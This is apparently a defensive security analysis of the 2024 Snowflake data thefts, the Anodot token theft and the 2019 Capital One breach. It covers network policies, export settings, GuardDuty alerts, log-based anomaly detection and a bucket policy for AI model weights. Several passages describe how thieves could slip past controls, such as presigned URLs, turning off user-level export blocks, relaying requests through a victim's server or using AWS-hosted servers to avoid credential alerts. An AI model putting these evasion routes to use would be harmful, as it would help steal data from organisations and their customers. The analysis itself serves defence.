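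There is only weak evidence about where the thieves used the tokens. They reportedly stole them, which suggests that they used them from other machines, because they would have had less need to copy them if they intended to work from inside Anodot. According to National Law Review, the data ShinyHunters leaked reportedly included tokens for Anodot users, so at least some tokens probably left Anodot's systems. But TechRadar's *Third-party integration tool Anodot data breach hits Snowflake customers* reports the group's claim that it had been inside Anodot's infrastructure "for some time", so it could have run queries from there, which would also have looked more normal in the victims' logs. Snowflake said it had noticed unusual activity but did not say whether the addresses were unusual.

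It seems somewhat more likely that the thieves replayed the stolen tokens from another machine for at least part of the theft. If so, a policy for Anodot's user would have made the tokens useless outside Anodot's network. The thieves might then have gone back and run the queries from Anodot, if they still had access, but Anodot would at least have had a chance to notice them.

Snowflake's response suggests that such a policy would have been practical. A spokesperson told Vicens that the company had disabled all user accounts "referencing Anodot". Many customers had evidently created a separate user for the vendor, which a user-level policy requires. A customer also doesn't have to wait for the vendor to replace a token, because disabling the user in Snowflake cuts off access.

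The kind of token also matters, and public accounts don't say which kind Anodot held. If it used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password, restricting the vendor's user to certain IP addresses would not have been enough. When an OAuth program asks for a new token, Snowflake ignores the user-level policy and applies the one on the integration or the account. Tenable's *3.1 Ensure that an account-level network policy has been configured* explains that a policy on the integration can limit the addresses from which a program may exchange a refresh token for a new access token. A customer should put the vendor's addresses there. The rules are easy to misread, and Snowflake's *OAuth authentication* is a notice about a change that Snowflake planned and then cancelled.

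If Anodot had already stopped working for Inditex when the thefts took place, Inditex could simply have deleted the vendor's access, which would have stopped a thief on any network, including Anodot's. When a vendor is still working for a customer and a thief sends queries from the vendor's systems, the customer can't use IP addresses to tell the thief's queries from the vendor's. It can only restrict which tables the vendor's user may read and how much data that user can export.

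## Limits on exporting data from Snowflake

A network policy limits who can connect to Snowflake. Once connected, users can normally export any data they can read, because Snowflake's export restrictions are off until the customer turns them on. In principle, these restrictions could have stopped a thief who had logged in, whether with an employee's password in 2024 or a vendor's token in 2026. But they mostly restrict the route data takes and do little to limit how much leaves.

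There are three main exits:

1. Outside storage. The user runs the COPY INTO command, which writes a table or query results as files to a bucket outside Snowflake. Snowflake calls this unloading.
2. An internal stage. The user unloads the data to file storage inside Snowflake, then downloads the files with the GET command.
3. Query results. The user runs an ordinary SELECT query and saves the rows that come back.

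Code running inside Snowflake can also send data to outside hosts. Customers control this route separately, with the outgoing rules described in Snowflake's *Network rules*. The published reports on the 2024 thefts don't mention this route.

The names in the table come from Snowflake's *Parameters*, which gives FALSE, or off, as the default for all five settings.

| Setting | What it refuses when on | Exit it restricts | Available in April 2024? |
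|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL | Unloads to a storage address typed into the command | Outside storage | Yes |
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_CREATION | New connections to private outside storage that use typed-in credentials | Outside storage | Yes |
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_OPERATION | Any transfer to or from private outside storage without a pre-approved connection | Outside storage | Yes |
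| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES | Unloads to an internal stage | Internal stage | Probably |
| ENFORCE_NETWORK_RULES_FOR_INTERNAL_STAGES | Requests to an internal stage on AWS from networks the customer's rules exclude | Internal stage and large query results | At least in preview |

### Unloading to outside storage

A thief with a bucket ready to receive the data can get around either setting if the other is off. The first setting stops the thief from typing the bucket's address into the unload command, but the thief can still create an external stage, a named object that stores the address and credentials, and unload to that. The second setting prevents the thief from creating the stage, but still lets them type the address into the command.

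The third setting is the strongest. It requires every unload to private storage to use a stage with a storage integration, a connection that administrators set up in advance. According to Snowflake's *CREATE STORAGE INTEGRATION*, the stage's address must match the integration's list of allowed locations, so Snowflake would reject the thief's bucket. Unlike the second setting, this one also covers older stages with stored credentials.

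The documentation describes the second and third settings as rules for private storage. A thief might therefore try exporting to a bucket that accepts uploads without credentials, so a customer should test whether Snowflake blocks this.

Customers could have used these settings before the thefts. Snowflake introduced all three together in its advice on preventing data exfiltration, and the consultancy phData (2024) recommended the first one on 4 April 2024. The earliest access Mandiant found was ten days later.

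### Restricting internal stages

The simplest way to restrict internal stages is to block unloads to them. It's unclear when Snowflake introduced the setting that does this, but it probably existed during the thefts, because Snowflake's 2025_01 change notice describes how the setting worked before those changes.

A customer can also restrict the download. On AWS, an internal stage is S3 storage, and the user's software fetches files from it with temporary credentials. As in the Capital One theft, S3 will serve the files to any network unless a policy prevents it. A Snowflake allowlist doesn't cover the stage by default, so a thief who obtained the credentials from a machine on the allowlist could download the files from a machine outside it until the credentials expired.

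The last setting in the table closes this gap by applying the customer's network rules to the stage. Snowflake's *7.33 Release Notes* (2023) announced a preview in September 2023, and Snowflake's *8.3 Release Notes* (2024) made private connections to AWS stages generally available the following January. The setting has several limits:

- It ignores older policies that list plain addresses instead of network rules, so those addresses have to be entered again as rules.
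- It ignores policies attached to a security integration, where a customer may have put a vendor's addresses.
- On the two cheaper editions of Snowflake, a rule for the stage can hold only ten address ranges.

A customer can't restrict the stage by IP address without restricting logins too. An address rule would have blocked the 2024 thieves at login, before they reached the stage. A rule that names a private endpoint can cover the stage alone, so staff could log in from anywhere but download files only through the company's own AWS network. Endpoint rules don't stop logins from the public internet, so a customer should test whether an endpoint rule stops downloads before relying on it.

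Snowflake also runs on Microsoft's Azure and Google's cloud, where network rules don't apply to stages. Customers there can call a function that blocks all public access to the stage. The function became generally available for Azure in August 2023, according to Snowflake's *7.28 Release Notes* (2023). Azure customers had to block every public address or none until March 2026, when Snowflake's *Block public access to internal stages with IP allowlist exceptions* (2026) announced a version that lets them list exceptions.

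Setting up a private connection leaves the public route open until the customer closes it. Snowflake's *Google Private Service Connect endpoints for internal stages* treats setting up the connection and closing the public route as separate steps, and recommends both.

### The 2024 commands against these settings

The thieves used much the same commands on many customers, according to TechNadu's *Around 165 Snowflake Customers Impacted in the Data Theft Incident*, which reports Mandiant's findings. Candid.Technology adds that they used temporary stages and saved the files to a local directory with the GET command.

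The table shows how three configurations affect the main steps, assuming the thief does not change any settings. The last column is for a customer who has blocked public internet access to the stage, using the Azure function or a working endpoint rule on AWS.

| Step | All three outside-storage settings on | Unloads to internal stages blocked | Stage closed to the public internet |
|---|---|---|---|
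| List tables | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Create a temporary internal stage | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| COPY INTO the stage | Allowed | **Refused** | Allowed |
| GET the files from a VPN or rented server | Allowed | No new files to download | **Refused** |

The settings that control exports to outside storage would not have stopped the theft, because the thieves wrote the data to storage inside Snowflake and downloaded it from there. They never had to give Snowflake the address of an outside bucket. A customer could have followed all of phData's advice on unloading and still lost the same tables.

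The block on internal unloads stops the COPY INTO command, which the thieves needed to turn a table into files. A thief with permission to read a stage could still download any files that the company's own jobs had already left there.

Restricting access to the stage can stop the theft one step later. But in spring 2024, a thief might have got round a network rule on an AWS stage with a presigned URL, a link that lets its holder download a file. According to Snowflake's *Network policies*, a 2024 change added a security token to these links and made them subject to the stage's network rules, so the rules may not have covered them before then.

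Under either of the last two configurations, a thief who couldn't unload data to an internal stage, or couldn't download it from one, could still have rented a cloud storage bucket and had Snowflake write the files there. A customer therefore needs to restrict both internal stages and external storage.

### Saving query results

Even with both kinds of storage restricted, a thief can run a SELECT query and save the results. The thieves may have done this. TechNadu and Candid.Technology say the thieves used SELECT to download individual tables, although Anvilogic, a security company, treats the same command as reconnaissance.

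Snowflake can hardly stop sending data to users' client software, because people use the platform to read query results. The ROWS_PER_RESULTSET setting caps the number of rows in a result, but it is off by default, and users can change it for their own sessions. Even a cap that users couldn't change would only make a thief run more queries. Another setting turns off the GET command in Snowflake's JDBC driver, which connects Java programs to the platform. Users can change that too, and it wouldn't have affected SnowSQL, the command-line program that Mandiant saw the thieves use for large exports.

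Saving query results is usually slower than downloading compressed files, but not slow enough to protect much. The JDBC driver fetches large results in chunks of up to 160 megabytes, several at a time. At 100 megabits a second, a modest speed for a rented server, the 1.3 terabytes of Ticketmaster data that a seller advertised would take about 29 hours to transfer. The thieves copied AT&T's files over 11 days.

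Snowflake logs a download from a stage as a distinct query type, GET_FILES, whereas a thief's SELECT query looks much like an analyst's.

Network rules on an AWS internal stage also restrict this exit. Snowflake counts the driver's downloads of result chunks as requests to the internal stage, and warns that they can fail if the customer's rules leave out the user's address. A thief on a VPN address outside those rules would have to keep each query's results small enough to fit in the reply. Copying a large table that way would take very many queries, which might have persuaded the thief to give up.

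### Whether the thieves could have turned the settings off

Only account administrators, who hold the ACCOUNTADMIN role, can change the outside-storage settings or the network setting for stages. Snowflake's *Changes to the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL and PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES parameters* explains that, before the 2025_01 changes, any user could change the block on internal unloads at the user level. In 2024, a thief logged in as an analyst could therefore have turned the block off for that analyst with one command and continued unloading data.

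Only an account administrator can now change the setting. A user-level value still overrides the account's, so an administrator can exempt one user without lifting the block for everyone. The update that introduced this restriction also made the setting for typed-in addresses adjustable for each user.

No one has published how many of the stolen accounts had administrator rights. Mandiant saw the thieves list their permissions before choosing database tables, which suggests they often didn't know what an account could do. An administrator account would have let them turn off every setting listed in the table and create a storage integration for their own bucket.

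For a thief without administrator rights, the export settings in 2024 would have worked as follows:

- The outside-storage settings alone would have made no difference to the recorded commands.
- The block on internal unloads would have refused those commands, but the thief could have removed it. It might still have saved some customers, because the thieves were working through many accounts with similar commands and may not have stopped to investigate an error.
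- Closing the stage to the public internet, with the outside-storage settings also on, would have been the best defence. On AWS it would probably have stopped bulk copying by thieves who did not think of presigned URLs, but they could still have taken small tables as query results.

An account-level allowlist would have been a better control against the same thieves, because it would have refused the login and so blocked all three ways of taking data out. The export settings are more useful where an allowlist can't help, such as when a thief sends queries from a vendor's systems. If the vendor only reads query results, as a monitoring service might, the customer can block unloads for the vendor's user without disrupting the service. The thief could then take data only as query results, and only from tables the vendor can read.

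### The work these settings interrupt

Companies routinely move data out of Snowflake, often with the same commands the thieves used. When Mandiant searched customers' logs for data staging, it had to filter out backups and traffic from common data-transfer tools, including Kafka and Spark.

The outside-storage settings break any job that supplies its own address or credentials. Tenable's *4.8 Ensure that the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL account parameter is set to true* warns of this and advises customers to find such jobs and move them to stages with storage integrations before turning the settings on. In *Data Factory to pull information from Snowflake using external stage*, a post on a Microsoft help forum, one customer reported that Data Factory, Microsoft's service for moving data between systems, couldn't extract their data while the settings were on. The customer understood that turning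 them off created a risk of theft and wanted a way to use Data Factory with the settings on.

Blocking unloads to internal stages affects other software. SAS's statistics software, for example, lets users name an internal stage for bulk transfers, according to *BL_INTERNAL_STAGE= Data Set Option*. A customer whose SAS jobs unload data this way would have to exempt the users that run them. Those users can probably read large tables, which would make their passwords valuable to a thief, so each exempted user needs its own narrow network policy.

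Closing the stage to public networks mostly affects people. An analyst at home could log in and run small queries, but large ones might fail unless the analyst's traffic went through the company's network.

### Reducing what an export contains

Customers can also limit the data in an export, whichever route a thief uses. A masking policy hides or replaces the values in a column, such as Social Security numbers, for roles that don't need them. A row access policy limits a role to certain rows, such as those for one sales region. Snowflake offered both by late 2023. They reduce the loss if a thief steals an ordinary analyst's password, but not if the stolen account has access to every row and the unmasked values.

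## Anomaly detection with GuardDuty and Snowflake's logs

Anomaly detection searches logs for unusual account behavior, which may reveal a thief who satisfies every access rule. Capital One's WAF role didn't normally list buckets, and few Snowflake analysts log in through the Mullvad VPN and unload whole tables. By the time an alert is raised, S3 or Snowflake has already answered at least one of the thief's requests.

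### What GuardDuty reads

AWS introduced its threat detection service, GuardDuty, on 28 November 2017 (*Announcing Amazon GuardDuty*, 2017), almost 16 months before the Capital One theft. According to AWS's early 2018 post *How we reduce complexity and rapidly iterate on Amazon GuardDuty*, the service analyses three kinds of log once a customer switches it on: CloudTrail's records of requests; VPC flow logs, which summarize network connections; and DNS logs, which show the site names the customer's servers look up.

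GuardDuty raises alerts, which AWS calls findings, when it matches addresses or domain names to lists of known malicious ones. It also builds a profile of normal activity in the account and flags departures from it, such as a user requesting a list of servers for the first time. To limit false alarms, AWS designed the 2018 profile-based alerts to require both a sensitive request and suspicious circumstances.

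GuardDuty displays each alert on a web page and sends it to CloudWatch Events, a service that can pass it to the security team or start a program. The alert itself doesn't block anything, but AWS reported in the same post that some customers had already written programs to isolate a server or replace its credentials when an alert arrived.

### The alerts available in March 2019

The most relevant GuardDuty alert covers credentials that AWS issued to a server but someone used from a computer outside AWS. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration* states that GuardDuty has detected this since the service launched. AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty* is consistent with that, since it records that the alert was renamed in September 2021 but gives no date when AWS added it.

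The Tor alerts are more confusing because GuardDuty had several with similar names. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Adds Three New Threat Detections* (2018) describes two that cover a customer's server connecting to the Tor network or acting as part of it, but Thompson's requests went from Tor to AWS. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes a different alert, which covers requests from a Tor exit node to list or describe a customer's resources. The release history doesn't show AWS adding this alert after launch, so it was very probably one of the original 34.

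Neither alert covered the copying itself. CloudTrail separates management events, which include listing an account's buckets, from data events, which include reading a file. Of these, GuardDuty analysed only management events until 31 July 2020, when AWS released S3 Protection, described in AWS's *Amazon S3 Protection in Amazon GuardDuty*. The Sync command lists the files in a bucket and reads them one at a time. These are all data events, so GuardDuty would not have detected them in 2019.

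Capital One could have looked for unusual reads in other ways. AWS previously offered anomaly detection for S3 in a separate product, Macie, and cut the price by over 80% when it moved the feature to GuardDuty, according to an announcement on AWS's *Category* page for GuardDuty. Customers could also write their own tests. At a security conference in August 2018, a Netflix engineer presented a way to detect stolen AWS credentials without a list of every address in use (Bengtson, *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*). A large bank with its own security engineers could have built something similar before the theft.

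### The recorded requests

The table shows how the two GuardDuty alerts apply to the requests in Martini's complaint, assuming that GuardDuty was enabled in the account and that Thompson sent her storage requests directly to AWS.

| Request (2019) | Alert for a server's credentials used outside AWS | Alert for a request from Tor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March: attempt from an IPredator address | Only if it used a server's role for an account-level request | No |
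| By 22 March: theft of the role's credentials | No | No |
| 22 March: List Buckets from Tor | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| 22 March: Sync from an IPredator address | No, because GuardDuty did not analyse file reads | No |
| 21 April: List Buckets from an IPredator address | **Yes** | No |

The credential theft is hard to detect because the server requests the credentials from a service inside the cloud, and that exchange doesn't appear in any of the three logs. The outside command that triggered it looks like ordinary web traffic in a flow log. In 2019, GuardDuty had an alert for servers that received connections from Tor, which might have applied if Thompson stole the credentials through Tor. But public web servers receive visits through Tor all the time, and AWS retired the alert in October 2020.

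GuardDuty should therefore have flagged the bucket listing of 22 March twice, with a credential alert, which AWS now rates high severity, and a Tor alert, which it rates medium. Together they fit the theft quite well, because there is no reason for a firewall's own credentials to be sent through Tor.

The attempt on 12 March could have triggered an even better warning, ten days before the copying. The credential alert covers attempted requests as well as successful ones, so GuardDuty would have raised it if Thompson already had the role's credentials and used them for an account-level request. If she only probed the firewall, there would probably have been no useful alert. Martini writes only that the address "attempted to access Capital One's data", which is consistent with either possibility.

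### Whether Capital One received an alert

It is not publicly known whether Capital One had GuardDuty on in the affected account, or whether GuardDuty raised an alert. Martini's description of the bank's logs mentions requests and connections but no alerts. It does show that the bank could trace the activity back to 12 March from those logs once the outside e-mail of 17 July prompted it to look. The e-mail arrived 117 days after the copying.

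The bank's regulator, the OCC, came closest to discussing alerts when it fined Capital One $80 million on 6 August 2020 (OCC, 2020). The failings listed in its order include a lack of "effective dispositioning of alerts", which means deciding what each alert indicates and what to do about it. Capital One must have received alerts to fail at this, so the finding suggests that it had detection tools and handled their output badly. But the OCC was describing the bank's cloud operations in general, and its order doesn't name a product or connect a particular alert to the theft.

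In August 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2019) published her request that Capital One explain by 19 August how it had fixed "the systems that failed to detect the breach". Neither the complaint nor the regulator's order identifies those systems.

Amazon and the senators argued mainly about how the thief got in and whether Amazon should have made the credentials harder to steal. AWS told Senator Wyden it believed that the thief had used server-side request forgery after getting through the misconfigured firewall (O'Gara, 2019). Wyden and Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon's failure to secure its services against this kind of attack was an unfair business practice (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). Their dispute doesn't show whether anyone at the bank saw an alert when the thief used the credentials.

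Three explanations fit the evidence: GuardDuty was off, it raised an alert that nobody acted on, or somebody had configured it to hide the alert. The last is quite plausible for a bank that was moving from its own data centres to the cloud. AWS warns that the credential alert also fires when a company routes its servers' internet traffic through its own premises, because the requests then reach AWS from an outside address. A bank with this kind of network in 2019 might have received many alerts about its own traffic, since AWS didn't change the alert to learn such locations and reduce false alarms until September 2021.

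GuardDuty customers had been able to archive unwanted alerts automatically since May 2018. AWS recommends a rule that matches both the alert type and the address of the company's gateway, which would have left alerts about Thompson's requests visible. A rule that archived every alert of that type would have hidden them.

### Forty minutes of copying

Whether an alert on 22 March could have protected the files depends partly on how long the copying took. Accounts of the theft often put the volume at about 30 gigabytes. That figure is unconfirmed but plausible, since it comes to about 300 bytes for each of 100 million people, and the one file that Martini names ends in "snappy.parquet", which indicates a compressed table.

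Copying 30 gigabytes takes four minutes at a gigabit a second, 40 minutes at 100 megabits a second, and almost seven hours at 10 megabits a second. Thompson's connection speed isn't public either, so the 40 minutes is only an illustration.

GuardDuty would have raised its alerts on the bucket listing, which probably came before the copying because Thompson needed the names. The gap between the two would have given the bank some extra time. If someone cuts off the role, the loss is:

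data copied = speed × (alert delay + response time − gap)

The result can't be less than zero or more than the total. AWS doesn't guarantee how quickly an alert will appear, though in its own demonstration with stolen credentials, the alert appeared shortly after the request. The table uses an assumed delay of 15 minutes, a speed of 100 megabits a second and a total of 30 gigabytes.

| Response | Copied if she began straight after the listing | Copied if she began 30 minutes after it |
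|---|---|---|
| A program cuts off the role in 1 minute | 12 GB | Nothing |
| An employee does it in 30 minutes | 30 GB | 11 GB |
| An employee does it the next morning | 30 GB | 30 GB |

So a well-run security team could easily have lost all the data, and even an automatic response might have saved only part of it. Martini gives no times of day, so we can't tell which column is closer to what happened.

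Even if the bank had responded only the next morning, it could have told its customers months earlier and called the FBI in March instead of July. A quick investigation might have prevented the intrusions against other organizations that prosecutors dated to 28 March and 5 April.

The short life of the credentials would not have helped, because AWS's credentials for servers last up to six hours, long enough to copy 270 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second.

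### Cutting off the role automatically

Capital One could have automated the response with tools that existed in 2019. When GuardDuty sent the alert, CloudWatch Events could have started a program to change the role's permissions or disconnect the server, though the result would have depended heavily on what the program did.

A common way to revoke stolen credentials is to attach a policy to the role that denies every request made with credentials issued before a certain time. The server soon obtains new ones, but the firewall was still misconfigured, so Thompson could have fetched new ones too. She would already have had the list of buckets, so she could have started copying immediately. In 2019 this would have raised no further GuardDuty alert.

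Even if she had listed the buckets again, the second warning could have come late. Since October 2018, customers have been able to choose whether GuardDuty notifies them about repeats of an existing alert every 15 minutes, every hour or every six hours (the default). A program that acts only when it receives a notification could therefore miss a thief who returns the same afternoon.

Denying the role all access until a person had investigated would have worked better, because it would also have made new credentials for the role useless. It would have caused Capital One little disruption. The firewall might have been unable to store its logs in S3, but it could probably have continued to filter traffic. Disconnecting the server would have stopped the theft of new credentials, and would have been the only one of these measures to stop a thief who relayed requests through the server. But it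 could have taken a customer website offline.

Companies hesitate to automate the denial of access because a false alarm about a payment system's role may stop payments. Capital One could have limited automatic denial to roles that could safely lose access for an hour. The WAF role would have been a good candidate because a false alarm about it would only have been a nuisance, but someone would have had to include it in advance.

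### What a thief could have changed, and what AWS has added

Thompson could have avoided the credential alert by using the stolen credentials from a server rented from AWS. At first, GuardDuty only detected credentials being used outside AWS, so it would have missed their use from another customer's AWS account. As a former Amazon engineer, she might well have thought of this if she had been worried about GuardDuty. AWS (2022) announced an alert for this case on 20 January 2022. It has since extended the alert to requests that arrive through another account's VPC endpoint, but only for services whose endpoint traffic CloudTrail can log.

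She could also have relayed her requests through the bank's server. AWS would then have seen the server's credentials coming from the server's own address, so neither alert would have fired. The bucket listing would still have been unusual for the role. In 2018, GuardDuty had alerts for unusual exploration of an account's resources, but it's unclear from the release history whether they covered listing buckets. According to that history, AWS retired an alert for unusual bucket listing in March 2021, when it introduced a new set of anomaly alerts.

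The alerts for reading files came in stages:

- In July 2020, S3 Protection arrived with 14 new alert types. New GuardDuty customers got it automatically, but existing customers had to turn it on.
- In December 2020, AWS added alerts for S3 requests from known malicious addresses (AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds three new threat detections* (2020)). IPredator, as a commercial VPN, might not have been among them.
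- In July 2022, AWS replaced an older alert for unusual reads with ones based on machine learning. These show where requests for a bucket usually come from and how many files the user normally retrieves, according to AWS (2022).

With S3 Protection on, GuardDuty would now flag the Sync command because the credential alert covers file reads as well as account-level requests, which closes the largest gap of 2019. A thief who already knew the bucket names would still trigger an alert on the first reads, although some files would be stolen before anyone could respond.

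Since December 2024, GuardDuty's Extended Threat Detection has also combined events that look like stages of the same attack into one alert. A sequence such as listing buckets through Tor and then reading thousands of files deserves one urgent alert instead of several minor ones.

AWS has also recently added alerts for credentials it issues to programs rather than to rented servers. In December 2025, it added an alert for credentials of Lambda functions, small programs that run on demand, being used outside AWS. In July 2026, it extended this alert to containers, which package a program with the software it needs, and added a second alert for container credentials used from another account. By late September, the second alert also covered Lambda, according to the China edition of AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty*. In March 2026, AWS also added an alert for access keys that it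 has reason to think are compromised.

If GuardDuty detects continued activity from an outside source, its model eventually classifies the source as normal, and GuardDuty stops raising the credential alert for it. This prevents a flood of alerts about a company's own gateway, but a patient thief could also use it to avoid later alerts if nobody investigates the first ones.

### Snowflake's logs

A Snowflake customer's GuardDuty could not have detected the 2024 thefts, because it analyses activity in the customer's own AWS accounts, and Snowflake runs its platform in accounts it controls itself. Logging in to Snowflake, unloading a table to an internal stage and downloading the files creates no CloudTrail entries in the customer's account. The customer might see something only if the thief used Snowflake to write to one of the customer's own buckets.

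Snowflake keeps its own logs, which customers can search with ordinary queries. The 2024 thieves left traces in both the login history, which records who connected, from which address and with what software, and the query history, which records the commands run.

| Log entry | What the thieves' activity looked like | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | A commercial VPN or a rented server | An employee travelling or using a personal VPN |
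| Client software | The thieves' own tool, or a database program new to that user | An analyst trying new software |
| Exploratory queries | Lists of users, roles and tables | A new analyst or an audit |
| Bulk export | COPY INTO a temporary stage, then GET | A backup or a scheduled transfer |

The name of the thieves' tool is the most specific of these, but customers could search for it only after someone had identified it. A thief can also change the name, because the client software reports it. The sequence of commands is harder to disguise, since a thief who wants whole tables has to export them. If the thief saves the results of SELECT queries instead, the number of rows may still stand out.

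Customers had more time to detect the Snowflake thieves than Capital One had to detect Thompson. The thieves took AT&T's data over 11 days, so a response on the first day could have saved much of it. Hourly log checks would have been fast enough, even though Snowflake's account-wide logs can lag behind events by an hour or more. Once alerted, the customer could have disabled the compromised user until any old tokens had expired.

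We don't know how many victims were watching their logs. Many may have learned of the danger only when Mandiant or Snowflake notified them, though some may have noticed something before then.

Logs are also one of the few defences when a thief sends queries from a vendor's systems, as may have happened in the Anodot case. The customer would have had to notice that the vendor's user was reading new tables or far more rows than usual. Snowflake did notice something unusual, but it had the advantage of being able to compare many customers' accounts.

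### False alarms

Each trace in the table has an innocent explanation, and innocent users vastly outnumber thieves. Suppose 1,000 employees each use Snowflake 250 days a year, or 250,000 user-days in total, and a thief uses one of their passwords on 10 days. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented to illustrate the problem.

A simple rule raises an alert whenever a user connects from a new address. If 2% of honest user-days involve a new address, the company gets 5,000 false alarms a year. Suppose the rule also catches the thief on 9 of the 10 days:

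share of alerts that are genuine = 9 / (9 + 5,000) ≈ 1 in 560

At 15 minutes each, the alerts would take about 1,250 hours a year to review, or most of one employee's working time. That employee would usually dismiss hundreds of harmless alerts in a row before a genuine one appeared, and would probably dismiss that one too.

Suppose the rule also requires unfamiliar client software and a bulk export on the same day. If honest users trigger it on only one user-day in 50,000, it raises 5 false alarms a year. Even if the stricter rule catches the thief on only 8 days, 8 of its 13 alerts are genuine. The company can then treat each alert as an emergency, and perhaps disable the user automatically.

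The stricter rule misses more thieves, however. A thief who uses the same software as the victim's analysts, or exports a little data each day, might never trigger it. A company can run both rules and use the broad one only to help investigate alerts from the strict one. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty*, a guide to running the service, has sections on reducing noise, notifying staff of high-priority alerts and automating responses to common ones.

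By this standard, GuardDuty's credential alert suited the WAF role, because requests from a server in an AWS data centre should not start coming from Sweden, whereas an employee might travel or change software. If the bank's own traffic did not set off the same alert, a single request from IPredator or Tor would have justified cutting off the role.

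## Setting a data perimeter around buckets of model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A developer can protect a bucket of weights with the same network rules that would have blocked direct copying from Capital One's buckets. The rules should be easier to keep strict for weights, because few identities need to read the files and nearly all of those identities belong to machines.

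### How a weights bucket differs from a bank's data store

Capital One had more than 700 buckets, and a bank's applications, analysts and partners all have reasons to read customer data. But an AI developer has only a few models that it most needs to guard. It may split each model into many files and save intermediate versions during training, but the same few programs read and write all these files.

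The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research on large models, internal use, the public service that answers customers' requests, and installations run by another organization. In the first four, a server in the developer's own network can read the weights. Users send the model text and get text back, so they never need to open the files.

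The second of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers, already keeps weights on servers and off laptops. A developer that follows it has no reason to let an office computer download the files. Staff can still start a job from their desks, and a server then reads the bucket through its own VPC endpoint.

The organization-wide network rule in AWS's sample allows requests from the company's office IP addresses as well as its VPCs. That suits a bank whose analysts open files at their desks, but on a weights bucket it would let a thief who controlled one office laptop use stolen credentials from that laptop.

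### Four needs that could require exceptions

A developer that serves customers around the world needs copies of the weights in several regions. S3's replication feature would need an exemption from the network rule. The developer could instead have a server read the files through an endpoint in one region and send them over a private connection to a server in another region. The second server would then write them through an endpoint there. This takes more work, but a developer releases a new model only occasionally.

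Some developers sell access to their models through another company's cloud. The partner's servers, which are on a network the developer doesn't own, then have to load the weights to answer requests. The developer can add an exception to its perimeter that names the partner's endpoint, preferably covering only a separate bucket that holds just the model the partner sells. If the developer instead delivers a copy to the partner's bucket, it needs no exception, but its own policies don't protect that copy.

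**Outside evaluators.** Most evaluators can test a model by sending it requests, without access to the bucket. Those who need to examine the weights can work on a server inside the developer's network, using a role created for them, so the policy has to allow a new role but not a new network. The security of the evaluator's own systems still matters. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a post on a compliance company's blog, says that independent testing creates another security boundary and that the AI developer Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside evaluators.

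Researchers' own experiments are the hardest case, because researchers start new servers, try unfamiliar tools and want copies of a model to modify. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to reduce the number of people with authorized access to weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A developer can give researchers a separate bucket and a shared VPC with its own endpoint, so that starting another server there doesn't require a policy change. But a team that opens a new VPC will need a new entry in the policy, and if this happens often, administrators will be tempted to admit every network the company owns.

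Network rules need fewer exceptions for model weights, at least for the bucket from which the developer serves a finished model, because the developer can name every role and endpoint that bucket needs. The research bucket's rules are more likely to loosen over time, which is a good reason to keep the two buckets separate.

### An example policy

The example below assumes that the weights bucket is in a dedicated AWS account and that the servers using it belong to other accounts in the same organization. The named roles are an inference role, a training role and an administrator's role.

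| Policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Bucket policy, statement 1 | Allow the inference role to list and read the files, and the training role to list, read and write them |
| Bucket policy, statement 2 | Deny everyone every S3 action if aws:PrincipalArn is not a named role |
| Bucket policy, statement 3 | Deny everyone every S3 action if aws:SourceVpce is not a named endpoint |
| RCP on the weights account | Deny everyone every S3 action if aws:VpceAccount is not an account that owns a named endpoint |
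| VPC endpoint policy on each named endpoint | Allow only the named roles, and only for the weights bucket and other company buckets the servers need |

The key aws:PrincipalArn holds the full name of the role that sent the request, and aws:VpceAccount holds the account that owns the endpoint the request came through.

Statement 1 is necessary because a role from another account needs permission from the bucket as well as from its own account. Statement 2 covers roles in the weights account, which need only one of those permissions. Without it, a forgotten role with broad permissions in that account could read the weights through a named endpoint. AWS's sample policy for a shared data store has only an allow statement, which names three roles and the accounts whose networks they may use, so a developer who copied it would leave this gap open.

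The two denials are in separate statements so that a request has to pass both tests:

deny ⇔ role not named ∨ endpoint not named

The policy contains no office address range, so S3 refuses every request that comes from the internet.

AWS's sample RCP also makes exceptions for AWS services and for roles with an exemption tag. This example omits both exceptions. Athena would therefore not work on these buckets, but nobody needs to query weights as a table. The RCP would also stop AWS services from writing logs to any bucket in the account, so the logs should go to a different account.

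The RCP is less precise than the bucket policy because it admits any endpoint in the listed accounts. It is still worth having because an administrator inside the weights account can't remove it, and it also covers any other bucket created there. The bucket policy uses the older key, aws:SourceVpce, because AWS recommends it when only specific VPCs should have access.

The endpoint policy blocks uploads to outside buckets. The servers should also be in private subnets, to close their other routes to the internet.

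Under these rules, administrators can change the bucket's settings only by using the administrator's role on a server behind a named endpoint, and a mistyped endpoint in the policy could lock them out. They should test the policy on a bucket of dummy files first.

### The Capital One and Anodot patterns

The table applies the policy to requests like those in the two thefts, assuming that each role has permission in its own account to read the weights. A careless administrator might have granted that permission.

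| Request to read the weights | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inference role's stolen credentials, used through IPredator | Refused | No named endpoint |
| Firewall's role, used from any network | Refused | Not a named role |
| Inference role, relayed through the server that holds it | **Served** | Role and endpoint are both named |
| Monitoring vendor's stolen credentials, used from any network | Refused | Not a named role |
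| Inference partner's stolen credentials, used from the thief's server | Refused | No named endpoint |
| Inference partner's credentials, used from the partner's systems | **Served** | Role and endpoint are both named |

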